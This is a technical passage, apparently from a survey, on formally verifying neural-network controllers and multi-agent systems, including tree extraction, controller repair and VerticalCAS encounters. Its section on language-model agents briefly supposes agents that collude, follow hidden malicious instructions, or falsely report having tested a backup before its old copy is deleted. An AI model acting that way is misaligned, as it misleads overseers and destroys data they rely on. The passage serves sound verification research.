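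Larger programs have more structure that a verifier can use. If a loop runs "until the deviation is below 50 feet", the verifier can rely on the deviation being below 50 feet when the loop ends. It can also leave out code that can't affect the property, such as a routine that records flight data. A network has no loop conditions, since it makes a new decision at every step. Training also tends to give every input some influence on every output, so the verifier usually can't leave out any part of the network.

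### Copying a network into a decision tree

One remedy is to translate the trained network into something more like a program, such as a decision tree. The tree applies tests such as "is x at most 12?", and each path through it is a list of simple inequalities leading to an action. A solver can use these inequalities directly.

Good trees are hard to train from scratch. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, therefore trained a network first and then copied it. Their algorithm, VIPER, repeats four steps and keeps the best tree:

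1. Run the current controller and record the states it meets. This is the network in the first round and the latest tree after that.
2. Label each state with the action the network would take, and add it to the training data.
3. Draw a sample from the data that favours states where a wrong action is costly.
4. Train a new tree on the sample.

Step 1 runs the tree because the tree's mistakes lead to states that the network never visits. The weight in step 3 is V(s) − minₐ Q(s, a). V(s) is the total reward if the network acts from state s onwards, and Q(s, a) is the total if the controller first takes action a and the network then takes over. The weight is large just before a crash and small where every action works about equally well.

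On the video game Pong, a tree with 769 nodes matched the network's perfect score. Without the weighting, the tree needed 7,967 nodes. For each of five states, Bastani and colleagues then computed how far the state could move before the tree changed its action, which took under three seconds per state. They also ran Reluplex, an early network verifier, on a separately trained network at the same five states. It took between 12 and 649 seconds for four of them and more than an hour for the fifth.

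This check covers only single decisions, because the researchers had no model of the game's physics. For a simpler version of Pong, they wrote a model and verified the closed loop. The ball has a minimum vertical speed, so if it starts in the upper half of the screen, it must return there within 40 steps unless the paddle misses it. A solver therefore has to check only 40 steps to prove that the paddle never misses, however long the game lasts.

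The tree for this game had 31 nodes and played 50 perfect games, but the solver found that when the ball starts near the edge of the screen, the paddle moves back and forth and may miss. The original network does not fail in this case, so copying it into a tree introduced the failure. Bastani and colleagues found the region where the tree chose a poor action and added one test at the top of the tree to choose a safer action there. Making the paddle slightly longer also fixed the problem. The solver proved each repaired version safe in under five seconds.

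The proof covers only the tree, so an engineer who wants its guarantee has to install the tree instead of the network. Bastani and colleagues point out that the network may have other failures. In principle, a verifier could bound the largest difference between the two controllers and treat it as a disturbance, but this requires analysing the network over every state, which the tree was meant to avoid.

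Copies can also perform worse than the original networks. For a simulated running robot called half-cheetah, the tree earned a reward of 4,014, 4% less than the network's 4,189. The tree had 9,757 nodes, so a person could hardly read it, though a solver could still use its structure. Bastani and colleagues report that networks outperformed short programs that other researchers had produced with a similar approach, even at balancing a pole on a cart.

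Whether a copy can be verified also depends on what the network learned to do. Xiong and Jagannathan (2021), in *Scalable Synthesis of Verified Controllers in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained networks to control a pendulum under two different rewards and made 50 copies for each reward, all of which multiplied the state by fixed numbers. When the reward covered only safety, which meant keeping the pendulum above the horizontal, an existing tool verified 35 of the 50 copies. When the reward also encouraged the pendulum to keep moving, the tool verified none. This was a single experiment on a simple system, and the unverified copies weren't necessarily unsafe, but the result matters because designers nearly always want a controller to do something besides stay safe.

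Some methods compute a table of every permitted action in each state instead of using a network. *dtControl 2.0* (2021) describes a tool that turns such tables into decision trees. Choosing one permitted action in each state can break a guarantee that the controller reaches its goal, because the tree may keep choosing an action that leaves the state unchanged. For example, a safe envelope for the altitude controllers could permit a correction of zero, since this never increases the deviation. A controller that always chose zero would be safe but would never return the aircraft to its assigned altitude.

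### Exact translation

Chang, Dahlin and colleagues (2023), in *Exact and Cost-Effective Automated Transformation of Neural Network Controllers*, avoid the gap between copy and original. Their method applies to ReLU networks that choose from a finite set of actions. It builds a tree whose tests compare weighted sums of the inputs with a threshold:

1. Start with all possible inputs at the top of the tree.
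2. Find a neuron that could be either active or inactive for the inputs that reach this point, and split on it.
3. Once no such neuron remains, the network's scores are linear. If different actions could still win, split on which score is higher.
4. When one action always wins, end the branch with that action.

The tree contains no branches for impossible combinations, which can make it much smaller. If a network has two inputs and one hidden layer of 100 neurons, the neurons divide the plane along 100 straight lines into at most 5,051 regions, whereas there are 2¹⁰⁰ combinations of cases if impossible ones are included. With 12 inputs, the limit rises to about 10¹⁵ regions. Chang and colleagues prove that the tree grows only polynomially with the width of the widest hidden layer, but it can still be very large.

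They report that verification was up to 21 times as fast with the tree as with the network on the mountain car task, in which a car has to rock its way up a hill, and twice as fast on the cart-pole task. The tree is faster to verify because it already leaves out the impossible cases. It chooses the same actions as the network, so an engineer can verify the tree and install the network. The tree isn't much easier for a person to understand, since its tests use weighted sums taken from the network.

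### Readable but undecidable

Replacing an unreadable network with a small decision tree that has simple tests does not make reachability decidable in general. Schilling and Zimmermann used a two-counter machine to prove that no algorithm can decide reachability for every network controller. They report that the same machine can be encoded in a decision tree whose tests compare one variable with a constant, so the result also holds for such trees.

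The tree's first tests can find the current line of the program, another test can check whether a counter is zero, and the leaf can give the changes to the line number and the counters. The plant then adds these changes to the state. An engineer could read the program from the tree and still have no general way to tell whether it ever stops, because its simple steps can repeat without limit.

In the simplified Pong game, a 40-step search amounted to a proof for all time because the ball has a minimum speed, which has nothing to do with the tree. A readable controller may still make it easier to guess an invariant.

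### Proofs from an explanation of the network

Researchers can also keep the network and try to work out what its weights compute, which is the aim of mechanistic interpretability. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) used explanations of this kind in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* to shorten proofs about the performance of 151 small transformers, the type of network behind language models. These transformers had learned to output the largest of a few numbers.

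Running a transformer on every possible input would prove how accurate it is, but even if each input is only four whole numbers from 0 to 63, there are 16.8 million of them. If the network gives most weight to the largest number and then copies it to the output, a proof can check these two steps separately and cover many inputs at once. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies and found that shorter proofs seemed to need more understanding of the network, and that more accurate explanations gave tighter bounds.

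The main difficulty was the part of the weights that no explanation covered. A short proof has to assume the worst about each small error that this part introduces, and the errors add up. *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) later applied the approach to networks that combine permutations. Its proofs guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks trained on permutations of five objects.

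These networks were not controllers. Each gave one answer to one input, with no plant or feedback, and the proofs bounded the share of correct answers. A controller that chooses well in 95% of states can still crash in the other 5%. In a closed loop, the unexplained errors would also affect the next state and could grow at every step.

### Controllers that act on cells

Before training starts, engineers can also choose a controller design that is easy to verify. *Taming Reachability Analysis of DNN-Controlled Systems via Abstraction-Based Training* (Tian, Zhi and colleagues, 2022) adds a layer at the front of the network to divide the range of each state variable into intervals. The rest of the network receives only the endpoints of the current intervals, so all states in the same intervals get the same action. The network is trained with this rounding in place, whereas Bak and Tran rounded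 the inputs of networks that had already been trained.

The verifier, BBReach, does not need to analyse the network's weights. It divides the reachable set along the edges of the cells, runs the network once for each cell, and encloses the plant's motion under the resulting action. It can then merge adjacent sets to keep their number down. To illustrate the potential gain, Tian and colleagues used an existing tool to analyse an ordinary network controlling a system with two state variables. After four control steps, the error bound was ±4.47 for the network's output and ±0.46 for the plant's motion. A controller that acts on cells eliminates the error from the network's output. They report that such controllers earn about as much reward as ordinary ones.

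The single altitude controller shows both the benefit and a possible drawback. Suppose the range from −1 to 1 is divided into four cells of width 0.5, and the controller corrects 1.2 times the deviation at the middle of the current cell. For x between 0 and 0.5, u is −0.3, so the next deviation lies between −0.3 and 0.2. For x between 0.5 and 1, u is −0.9, so the next deviation lies between −0.4 and 0.1. The negative cells mirror these. Simple interval arithmetic, which raised a false alarm for the original network, now proves that the deviation never leaves the range from −1 to 1. But the deviation no longer settles. Starting from 0.05, for example, it alternates forever between −0.25 and 0.05. Smaller cells would reduce this oscillation but give the verifier more cells to check.

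### Controllers that are circuits

In *Differentiable Weightless Controllers*, Kresse and Lampert (2025) train a controller that is exactly a digital circuit. It first compares each input with 63 thresholds and records a 1 for each threshold the input has reached and a 0 for each of the others. With thresholds of −1, 0 and 1, for instance, an input of 0.4 would become 1, 1, 0. Two layers of lookup tables then process these bits. Each table uses six bits to select one of its 64 stored bits as output. Finally, the circuit counts the 1s in each group of output bits and looks up the action for that count.

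A lookup table's output jumps between 0 and 1, so it has no slope for ordinary training to follow. Kresse and Lampert use an approximate slope during training to adjust both the stored values and the connections between tables. The finished circuit contains no multiplication, so the controller avoids the rounding errors that can make an installed network behave differently from the verified one. The verifier still has to account for rounding in its model of the plant.

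They compared these circuits with ordinary networks on five simulated robots. The table gives the median reward of ten trained controllers:

| Robot | Ordinary network | Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Ant | 5,600 | 5,700 |
| HalfCheetah | 11,500 | 7,500 |
| Hopper | 2,800 | 3,100 |
| Humanoid | 6,200 | 6,100 |
| Walker2d | 5,000 | 5,000 |

Four of the five robots lose little or nothing, but HalfCheetah loses 35%. Low precision alone doesn't explain this, because a network with two- or three-bit weights scored 10,500 on the same task.

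The experiments measured reward and didn't include safety proofs. Even an exact circuit can have too many cells to check one by one. HalfCheetah has 17 inputs, and dividing each into 64 intervals gives about 5 × 10³⁰ cells. A proof is practical only if the loop reaches a small share of them.

### Training the network to suit the verifier

An engineer can also keep an ordinary network and train it so that the verifier's bounds become tighter. Suppose the single altitude controller has a gain of g instead of 1.2, and the verifier uses linear bounds with the best possible slope. For a deviation between −1 and 1, the results are:

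| Gain | True range after one step | Range the verifier can prove |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | ±0.2 | ±0.6 |
| 1 | 0 | ±0.5 |
| 2/3 | ±0.33 | ±0.33 |

A gain of 1 is best in reality because it removes the whole deviation in one step. But training that minimised the provable range would choose 2/3, which takes longer to settle. Two controllers with a gain of 2/3 would also be safe together, since their total gain of 4/3 is below 2, but only by luck, because the training considered just one controller.

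Harapanahalli and colleagues put the bounds from CROWN directly into the loss that training minimises. A loss of zero verifies the controller over the whole region, so they don't need a separate verification stage. They also found that the way a formula is written can decide whether the proof succeeds. In one small example, their condition requires a quantity to be at most zero. Its computed upper bound is 1.5 when the formula is multiplied out, so the proof fails, but exactly 0 when the formula is factored, so the proof succeeds. Multiplying out repeats a variable, and interval arithmetic loses the link between the repeated copies, as it did between x and u.

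Training of this kind can greatly reduce the work of verification, as it did for the robustly trained navigation network in the 2026 competition. But it doesn't make the network more readable, and the engineer still has no parts to write contracts for.

### Repairing a controller after a failed proof

Readable structure can also help after a proof has failed. Retraining may fix one failure and cause another elsewhere. Kresse and colleagues instead repair individual cells of a controller, using a method called ReachECO. The name refers to engineering change orders, which are small corrections to a finished circuit. The method works as follows:

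1. Compute the reachable states one control step at a time, as a collection of boxes that each lie in a single cell.
2. If the action for a box could lead to an unsafe state, search for a different action that is safe for the whole box.
3. If there is none, go back to the previous box on the same path and search for two safe steps in a row, then three, and so on.
4. Choose one action for each affected cell so that all the repairs work together.
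5. Recompute the reachable states from the earliest step that the changes affect.

The search goes backwards because the last state before a failure may be too late to repair. Suppose a car is 4 metres from a wall and moving at 3 metres per step, and braking lowers its speed by 1 metre per step before the car moves. The controller brakes only within 2 metres of the wall, so the car first moves to 1 metre away. It then brakes to a speed of 2 and hits the wall. No action in that last state could have prevented the crash. If the car brakes one step earlier, it moves 2 metres, then 1 metre, and stops 1 metre from the wall, so the repair belongs in the earlier state.

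A box may spread over several cells after one step, and each resulting box needs its own safe continuation. ReachECO also records states from which no available action can prevent a violation and treats them as unsafe, so it doesn't search from them again.

Repairs can conflict because each cell has only one action. One repair might require the car to steer left in a cell where another requires it to steer right. Each repair is sound alone, but the controller can't make both, much as two individually safe controllers can fail together. A constraint solver looks for a choice of actions that satisfies every repair and stays close to the original controller. If none exists, ReachECO moves some of the conflicting repairs to an earlier step, where the car may be able to avoid that cell. If the conflict remains once the repairs have moved back to the starting states, ReachECO returns "unknown".

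ReachECO merges boxes that lie in the same cell to save time, which can cause false alarms. When a merged box fails, the tool repeats the previous step without merging. If the violation disappears, no repair is necessary.

For a differentiable weightless controller, the repair is a small additional circuit. It identifies the repaired cells from the threshold bits and adds a stored correction to the controller's output. In every other cell the correction is zero, so the output is unchanged.

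Kresse and colleagues tested the method on three tasks:

| Task | Controllers | Time | Cells changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control behind a car at constant speed | 5 | 19 s on average | 12.6% on average |
| Spacecraft docking | 3 | 15, 23 and 65 minutes | 5, 0 and 3,309 |
| Steering a car between obstacles | 1 | 42 s | 39 |

All nine controllers passed verification. The proofs for the cruise controllers hold for unlimited time, and these controllers' mean reward rose from 2,434 to 3,861 after the repair. When Kresse and colleagues instead retrained the original cruise controllers with a method that was also given only the unsafe states, none of the retrained controllers was safe in every simulated run. Alternating retraining with verification did produce proofs, but the states that make a crash unavoidable had to be specified in advance, and the proces changed the action in about 97%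 of the cells.

ReachECO also runs much faster when it is given those states in advance. For a smaller set of starting states, the cruise-control repair took 163 seconds when the tool didn't record dead ends, 29 seconds when it learned them during the run, and 3 seconds when it had the exact set from the start.

The docking task covers a larger starting region than the competition version, which nobody has fully solved. The proof follows the spacecraft for more than 850 steps until it docks. But Kresse and colleagues trained their own controllers, so the proof doesn't verify the network used in the competition. Before repair, the third docking controller was safe in only 76% of simulated runs from the starting region. The repair changed 3,309 cells, less than 0.001% of the total.

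Some repairs may have fixed failures that could never happen. The steering controller had no collisions in 1,000 simulated runs, but verification failed at the third step. Several repaired cells lie in places that those runs almost never visited. Kresse and colleagues acknowledge that the failure could be rare or a false alarm from the over-approximation. The repair makes the proof succeed either way, but it also changes some actions that may have been harmless.

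### What ReachECO's completeness covers

Kresse and colleagues prove that ReachECO always terminates and that any controller it certifies is safe in the model. They also prove a form of completeness. If some controller with the same cells and the same possible actions would pass the verifier's check, an exhaustive search finds a certified repair, provided the constraint solver doesn't time out.

ReachECO can fail to find a repair and return "unknown" even when a safe controller exists for the real system. The cells may be too coarse, for example when two states in the same cell need different actions. The enclosures may also be so loose that even a safe controller fails the check.

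An exhaustive search over all actions is rarely practical, and Kresse and colleagues call it "largely aspirational". In the cruise-control results above, searching over 11 actions took too long for the larger starting region, so the tool could try only full braking as a repair. The completeness guarantee therefore covers only repairs that use full braking. This restriction is sensible for a car approaching another from behind, but no single action is always safe for an aircraft between two others.

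The proofs also depend on formulas that enclose the plant's motion, which Kresse and colleagues wrote separately for each task. They disclose that generative AI tools helped derive the first versions of the formulas for motion between control steps, and that they reviewed this work. An error in the formulas could make a certificate wrong even if the circuit and the search were correct.

Each of the three tasks has a single learned controller and only a few state variables. The docking figures imply more than 330 million cells for one spacecraft, and adding a second spacecraft with the same cells would square that number.

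## Verifying several learned agents that act together

A second spacecraft at the docking target would add cells, and it would also have its own trained network, sensors and perhaps a memory of what it had observed. An engineer could no longer describe the first spacecraft's surroundings with just the laws of motion and a few bounded disturbances, because those surroundings would include another trained network.

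*LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents* describes such systems with three rules, which apply at every step:

- Agent i observes oᵢ(x), which may be only part of the shared state x.
- Its network takes this observation and the agent's memory hᵢ, and returns an action aᵢ and a new memory.
- The next state is any member of a set τ(x, a₁, …, aₙ), which depends on all n actions.

The property usually mentions only x, but the verifier has to track both x and every agent's memory. Suppose each altitude controller remembers its gain, which starts at 1.2 and halves whenever the deviation changes sign. Together, two such controllers take a deviation of 1 to −1.4, then 0.28, then 0.112, and it keeps shrinking, so the memory prevents the interaction failure. But a verifier that let the gains take any value from 0 to 1.2 at every step would still report the divergence seen with fixed gains of 1.2,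 which these controllers cannot produce.

The memory values an agent can reach also depend on its partner. Starting from a deviation of 1, one of these controllers running alone halves its gain once and stays at 0.6. With its partner running, it halves the gain twice and reaches 0.3, a value that an analysis of the controller alone would miss.

### When is it enough to check each agent?

In their 2026 survey, Marzari and colleagues define failure for a cooperative team in which each agent acts on its own observations and memory. Let fᵢ be agent i's network, Hᵢ* the set of memories it can really reach, and Y a set of unsafe outputs. The team fails if

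fᵢ(h, oᵢ) is in Y for some agent i and some h in Hᵢ*.

A team fails when at least one member breaks the rule. According to the paper, engineers can check the agents independently and in parallel "without added conservatism", because the worst performer determines the team's safety.

Under this definition, a team can count as safe even if the aircraft diverges, as the original altitude controllers without memory show. Let Y contain every correction in the wrong direction and every correction of more than 1.5 times the deviation. Both controllers correct by 1.2 times the deviation, so neither ever produces an output in Y, but the aircraft still diverges. Lowering the limit from 1.5 to 1 would rule out this pair but, like the contract on gains, would also reject some harmless pairs. So the claim about conservatism is true if safety means avoiding outputs in Y, but not if it means keeping the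 aircraft near its altitude.

No other choice of Y would remove the problem. For example, two robots at opposite ends of a narrow gap can each go or wait, and they crash only if both go. If Y contains "go", neither robot may ever enter the gap, and otherwise both may enter at once. A local rule can exactly match a requirement on a joint decision only when every combination of individually permitted actions is safe, as when each robot just has to avoid a wall on its own side. A right-of-way rule would prevent the crash, but it needs a different Y for each robot, and the definition uses the same Y for all.

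Independent checking also requires knowing Hᵢ*, which depended on the partner for the controllers with memory. An engineer can replace it with a larger set that covers every possible partner, but this causes false alarms.

Marzari and colleagues are aware that their definition may be too narrow. They leave open when checking each agent separately is enough to guarantee a team's safety, and how verification should treat coordination that exists only in the agents' memories. The definition also assumes that the agents cooperate. If they faced opponents, a verifier would have to consider the worst those opponents could do.

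### Two aircraft that both carry VerticalCAS

In the versions of VerticalCAS described so far, the intruder flies level. *Verifying Strategic Abilities of Neural-symbolic Multi-agent Systems* (Akintunde, Botoeva and colleagues, 2020) gives the intruder its own copy of the system and lets its pilot respond too. Each of the nine networks has seven hidden layers of 45 neurons and a fourth input for the other aircraft's climb rate. No network receives the other aircraft's advisory, so it can respond to a climb only after the climb has begun.

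One failure follows from the equations without any search. If h is the intruder's altitude minus the ownship's, one second of flight gives

h' = h − (v₁ − v₂) − (a₁ − a₂)/2

where v₁ and a₁ are the ownship's climb rate and acceleration, and v₂ and a₂ are the intruder's. The ownship's network receives h, v₁, v₂ and the time τ until the aircraft lose horizontal separation. The intruder's network receives −h, v₂, v₁ and τ. Now suppose the aircraft are at the same altitude with equal climb rates and the same previous advisory. Both systems then use the same network with the same inputs, so they issue the same advice. If the pilots also respond alike, h stays at zero until the aircraft meet.

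Retraining can't remove this interaction failure, because it doesn't depend on the weights. It occurs only if the pilots respond identically. If their accelerations differ by 2 ft/s², the aircraft are a foot apart after one second, and the networks may start to give different advice. But no verifier could prove safety for every pilot response if the starting states include such an encounter. The designers would have to break the tie, for instance with a radio message that assigns the climb to one aircraft.

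The experiments by Akintunde and colleagues did not include this case. Their aircraft start between 32 feet below and 92 feet above each other's altitude, measured as h, with the ownship descending at 5 feet per second and the intruder climbing at 5. They checked two properties at second k:

- The ownship's pilot can ensure that the aircraft are more than 100 feet apart, whatever the other pilot does.
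- The intruder's pilot has no way to prevent this separation.

The second property is weaker. Suppose the aircraft are safe only if one climbs and the other descends. Neither pilot can ensure this alone, because the other may make the same choice. But the intruder's pilot can't prevent it, because for each choice that pilot makes, the opposite choice by the ownship's pilot keeps the aircraft safe. So the weaker property can hold when both pilots could act correctly but neither knows what the other will do.

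To check these properties, Akintunde and colleagues unrolled the joint system into mixed-integer programs, as they had done for one aircraft. Each pilot has two accelerations to choose from at each step, which gives four combinations per second and 1,024 sequences in five seconds. With K agents and b choices each, there are bᴷ combinations per step. These are the times for the first property when a single large program covers all the sequences:

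| Second checked | h near −30 ft | h near 10 ft | h near 50 ft | h near 90 ft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 s | 0.08 s | 0.05 s | 0.04 s |
| 2 | 0.5 s | 4.2 s | 0.2 s | 0.2 s |
| 3 | 303 s | 994 s | 0.7 s | 0.9 s |
| 4 | Over 1 hour | Over 1 hour | 3.2 s | 3.4 s |
| 5 | Over 1 hour | Over 1 hour | 9.6 s | 9.2 s |

Writing a separate program for each sequence was sometimes faster for the two closest encounters, but it never checked more than three seconds of the encounter within the hour. Close encounters are probably harder because a small change in altitude can change which aircraft should climb, so more advisories remain possible. Akintunde and colleagues name scalability as the main challenge.

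A positive answer in this study is weaker than a safety proof. It shows that a pilot can reach safety by choosing well among the permitted accelerations, but a safety proof would have to cover every permitted choice. All the encounters also start inside the 100-foot band and end with τ at 20 seconds or more, so they test whether the aircraft can leave the band long before a collision could occur.

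### Agents with memory

*LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents* tested teams of two and four agents that must spread out over an equal number of landmarks without colliding. Each agent observes the positions of all agents and landmarks, and its network stores memory in two recurrent layers of eight neurons. The agents can start anywhere in a square two units wide. The tool first computes bounds on every state and memory, uses them to determine the behavior of as many neurons as it can, and passes the rest to an exact solver.

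The checks covered time bounds up to nine, and the running time grew almost exponentially with the bound. Both properties concern only the first agent. One requires it to keep returning to within 0.1 of a landmark, and the other requires it to reach a landmark and stay there. A collision between two agents would violate neither property. The paper reports that the formula for staying holds and the formula for returning fails, but staying at a landmark implies returning to it, so the two formulas were probably swapped.

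The method can also prove properties over unbounded time by finding an invariant that includes the memories as well as the physical state. For a single pole-balancing agent with two layers of 16 neurons, this took between 5 and 12 seconds. The paper reports no such proof for a team.

### Any number of identical agents

A proof about a team of four robots doesn't cover a team of five, so parameterised verification tries to prove a property for every team size at once. *Automatic Verification of Parameterised Interleaved Multi-Agent Systems* (2013) notes that no algorithm can do this for all systems, but restrictions can make the problem solvable. The paper considers agents that take turns and doesn't include neural networks. For the class of systems and properties it covers, a statement about any two agents holds in every larger team if it holds in a team of exactly two.

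Kouvaros, Botoeva and De Bonis-Campbell extended parameterised verification to agents with neural networks in *Formal Verification of Parameterised Neural-symbolic Multi-agent Systems* (2024). All the agents are copies of one template, and they act at the same time. An agent's next state may depend on which actions occurred in the team, but not on which agents performed them or how many did.

This restriction lets one artificial agent represent an unlimited number of real ones. The verifier keeps the few ordinary agents that the property mentions and adds a "zero-one" agent that records which individual states and actions are present somewhere in the rest of the team. It records only presence or absence, so ten resting agents look the same as one. Kouvaros and colleagues prove that this small model includes every behaviour of every larger team. They also prove that, for any fixed number of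 steps, some large enough real team can do everything the small model does. Any violation in the small model can therefore also occur in a real team of some size.

The test is a guarding game. Every agent starts with 3 health points, can have at most 4, and dies at 0. In each round, a guard loses 2 points and a resting agent gains 1, but if nobody guards, everyone loses 3. The network receives only the agent's own health and decides whether to volunteer. Ordinary code then lets a volunteer either guard or rest.

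The verifier found that two agents can both survive two rounds but not three, while a team of three has a way to keep any chosen pair alive for all five rounds checked. The arithmetic is easy to follow by hand. With two agents taking turns to guard, the health points go from (3, 3) to (1, 4) to (2, 2), and the next guard dies. With three agents they go

(3, 3, 3) → (1, 4, 4) → (2, 2, 4) → (3, 3, 2) → (1, 4, 3) → (2, 2, 4)

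and then repeat. Three agents can therefore survive forever, provided the network volunteers at 3 and 4 points.

Survival is possible but not guaranteed. Every agent may rest in the first round, in which case each drops from 3 points to zero. The verifier confirmed that this failure can occur after one step in the small model. It is a simple interaction failure, since each agent is allowed to rest and relies on another to guard.

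Although each agent's network has only two hidden layers of four neurons, a direct check of six agents, with 48 hidden neurons in total, exceeded the one-hour limit at four rounds. Long horizons remained a problem with the small model, and some of its checks also reached the limit, at three and six rounds.

The restriction on counting excludes many physical systems. If altitude controllers each have a gain of 0.9, the loop settles with two of them and diverges with three. A model that records only whether some controller is correcting represents both teams identically. The same problem arises when robots push the same object or draw on the same battery, because the sum of their actions matters.

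### A separate certificate for each agent

A barrier certificate can also cover a team of any size if each agent can comply with it using only what it observes. For example, if robots on a flat floor must stay more than 1 metre apart, each robot can be limited to moving (d − 1)/4 metres in the next step, where d is the distance in metres to its nearest neighbour.

If two robots are D metres apart, each has a nearest neighbour at distance D or less, so each moves at most (D − 1)/4 metres per step. Together they reduce the margin, D − 1, by at most half, so it never reaches zero, however many robots are on the floor. This also works when robots have a limited view, because a robot that can't move more than 1 metre per step can ignore everything beyond 5 metres.

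The rule works because each robot uses only its own share of the margin. If each robot instead assumed that its neighbour would stand still and used 0.6 of the margin, two approaching robots would close the gap between them by 1.2 times the margin in a single step and come too close.

This argument proves that the rule is safe, but a verifier still has to show that the network obeys the limit for every observation. That check covers single decisions, and it only has to be done once if all the robots run the same network. The proof doesn't guarantee progress, because standing still always satisfies the rule and the robots could block one another forever. It also assumes that a robot can stop instantly. For vehicles with momentum, the certificate has to include speed, and a vehicle between two others may have no permitted action left.

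When designers can't derive a rule by hand, they can train a second network as the certificate, as in the docking task. Testing the certificate's conditions only on sampled states does not prove them. Marzari and colleagues describe verifying learned certificates as a problem in its own right, and say that such methods shift the burden of verification instead of removing it.

Verifying a certificate for a team can take a lot of computation. The certificate's value after a step depends on where the neighbours have moved, so the verifier has to include their networks. If each robot observes its four nearest neighbours, and their moves depend on four neighbours each, one check can involve five copies of the network and the positions of up to 21 robots. Until someone completes that check, a trained certificate is unproven, even if it has never failed in simulation.

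### Language-model agents

Language models can also act as agents when software lets them call tools and exchange messages. Their networks are far beyond the sizes that joint verification has reached:

| Team | Agents | Hidden neurons in each network | Longest horizon checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft with VerticalCAS | 2 | 315 | 5 steps |
| Agents covering landmarks | 2 or 4 | 16 | Time bound of 9 |
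| Guarding game | Any number | 8 | 5 steps |

A VerticalCAS network with 315 neurons has about 13,000 parameters, and the guarding network has about 38. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, has 175 billion, or 13 million times as many as the VerticalCAS network. The 2026 competition for closed-loop verification tools tested one controller at a time and used networks of up to a thousand neurons.

Transformers, the networks behind language models, are hard to verify for reasons besides their size. Marzari and colleagues point out that these networks contain operations that are not piecewise linear, so the exact two-case encoding of a ReLU doesn't work for them. Transformers also work on histories of varying length. The survey's table of tools has only one entry for transformers, which covers the robustness of single decisions. The number of possible inputs is also a problem, since a vocabulary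 of 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) allows about 10⁴⁷⁰ prompts of 100 tokens, and few requirements narrow the check to a small region of them.

A model checker can still analyse the software around the language models. The engineer models the message protocol and the permitted tool calls, and allows each language model to return any output. The systems of Akintunde and colleagues and of Kouvaros and colleagues already suit this approach because they separate the network from the ordinary code that determines which actions an agent may take after the network produces an output. Replacing the network with an unrestricted choice of outputs gives an over-approximation that covers every possible language model.

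Suppose two language-model agents manage two copies of a backup. Agent A may delete copy 1 only if copy 2 exists, and agent B may delete copy 2 only if copy 1 exists. The software checks this condition when an agent asks for permission, and the agent deletes the copy later. If only one agent acts, one copy always survives.

The model needs only 16 states: each copy exists or doesn't, and each agent has permission or doesn't. A model checker would quickly find this run:

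1. A asks for permission while copy 2 exists, and receives it.
2. B asks for permission while copy 1 exists, and receives it.
3. A deletes copy 1.
4. B deletes copy 2.

Two agents can both follow the rule "delete a copy only if another exists" and still delete both copies of a backup when both check before either deletes. If the software instead checks the condition and deletes the copy in one indivisible operation, "at least one copy exists" becomes an invariant. The proof then holds for any two language models, including two that collude or follow malicious instructions hidden in a document. It doesn't need a separate model of their messages, because it already allows each agent to make any sequence of permitted calls.

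The proof depends on the list of tools being complete. If one tool runs arbitrary commands, an agent can delete both copies without asking, which breaks the invariant. The proof also cannot establish progress, because a model that may give any answer may also do nothing. Treating the model's output as a free choice was also too weak to prove the racetrack car of Christakis and colleagues safe. The backup is easier to protect because ordinary code can block a deletion, whereas a moving car has to be steered.

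An engineer may also want to know how likely the agents are to take the four steps above, or whether either agent has a reason to take them. Modeling their actions as free choices can't answer these questions because it includes neither probabilities nor goals. In *Semantic Foundations of Neuro-Symbolic Multi-Agent Systems*, Gutierrez (2026) proposes a game-theoretic model that combines networks' probabilistic outputs with strategic reasoning, and writes that formal foundations for such systems remain limited.

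Failures caused by the content of agents' messages are the hardest to specify formally. Suppose agent A falsely reports that it has tested a backup, and agent B, which is allowed to delete the old copy after a successful test, relies on the report and deletes it. Every call is permitted and one copy still exists, so the invariant holds, but that copy may be unreadable. To prevent this, the software would have to run the test itself and record the result where neither agent can change it.

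## Search, sampling and run-time guards where proof is out of reach

Some learned controllers, such as language models and Baidu's driving system Apollo with its 18 learned models, are too large for a proof. Engineers can instead search for failures in a simulator, estimate how often failures occur, or add a guard that takes over when an action looks dangerous. None of these methods covers every behaviour, and their results are easy to overstate.

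### Steering a simulator towards failures

Most runs of a random simulation are uneventful, so a directed search uses the outcome of each run to choose the next one. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) lists what such a search needs: a system to test, a range of permitted inputs, fitness functions that score each run, and an oracle (a rule for deciding whether a run passed). When the goal is to violate a stated requirement, researchers call the search falsification.

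Suppose the two altitude controllers, which together correct 2.4 times the deviation, start with a deviation between −1 and 1 and must keep it within 7 for six steps. The score is the smallest distance to that limit during the run. A start of 0.5 peaks at 3.76 and scores 3.24. The optimiser tries nearby starts, finds that 0.6 scores 2.48, and continues from there. When the search reaches a start of 0.95, the deviation peaks at 7.15, which violates the limit.

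This works because the score falls steadily as runs get closer to the failure. A failure caused by a sudden jump, such as the one Bak and Tran suspected where an angle switches from −π to π, may not affect the scores of neighbouring runs.

A violation found this way is a counterexample for the simulated system. If the search finds none, untested inputs may still cause failures, and the number of runs without a violation does not provide an estimate of how rare those failures are.

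### Four driving features and their referee

*Testing Autonomous Cars for Feature Interaction Failures using Many-Objective Search* (Ben Abdessalem, Panichella and colleagues, 2018) tests SafeDrive, a partial self-driving system from the company IEE, with a search designed specifically to find interaction failures. SafeDrive's four features are cruise control, traffic sign recognition, pedestrian protection and emergency braking. All four can brake and accelerate, so an integration component uses a set of rules to decide which command reaches the car. IEE's engineers had written two alternative sets of rules to resolve the conflicts they knew about.

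Each test sets up a car, a car ahead, a pedestrian, a traffic sign and one of ten levels of fog. The search has a separate goal for every combination of a branch in the integration component's rules and a safety requirement. For each goal, a test receives a score between 3 and 0:

- The score stays above 2 until the test executes the chosen branch.
- It then stays above 1 until the integration component replaces the responsible feature's command with a less safe one, for example 20% braking when pedestrian protection asked for 80%.
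- After that, it falls towards 0 as the car gets closer to violating the requirement. A distance of d metres to the pedestrian contributes d/(d + 1), so 4 metres gives 0.8 and 1 metre gives 0.5.

The optimiser keeps the best test for each unmet goal, then combines and alters these tests to produce new ones. When a test violates a requirement, the researchers run it again with only the responsible feature active. They count the violation as an interaction failure only if that feature passes the test alone.

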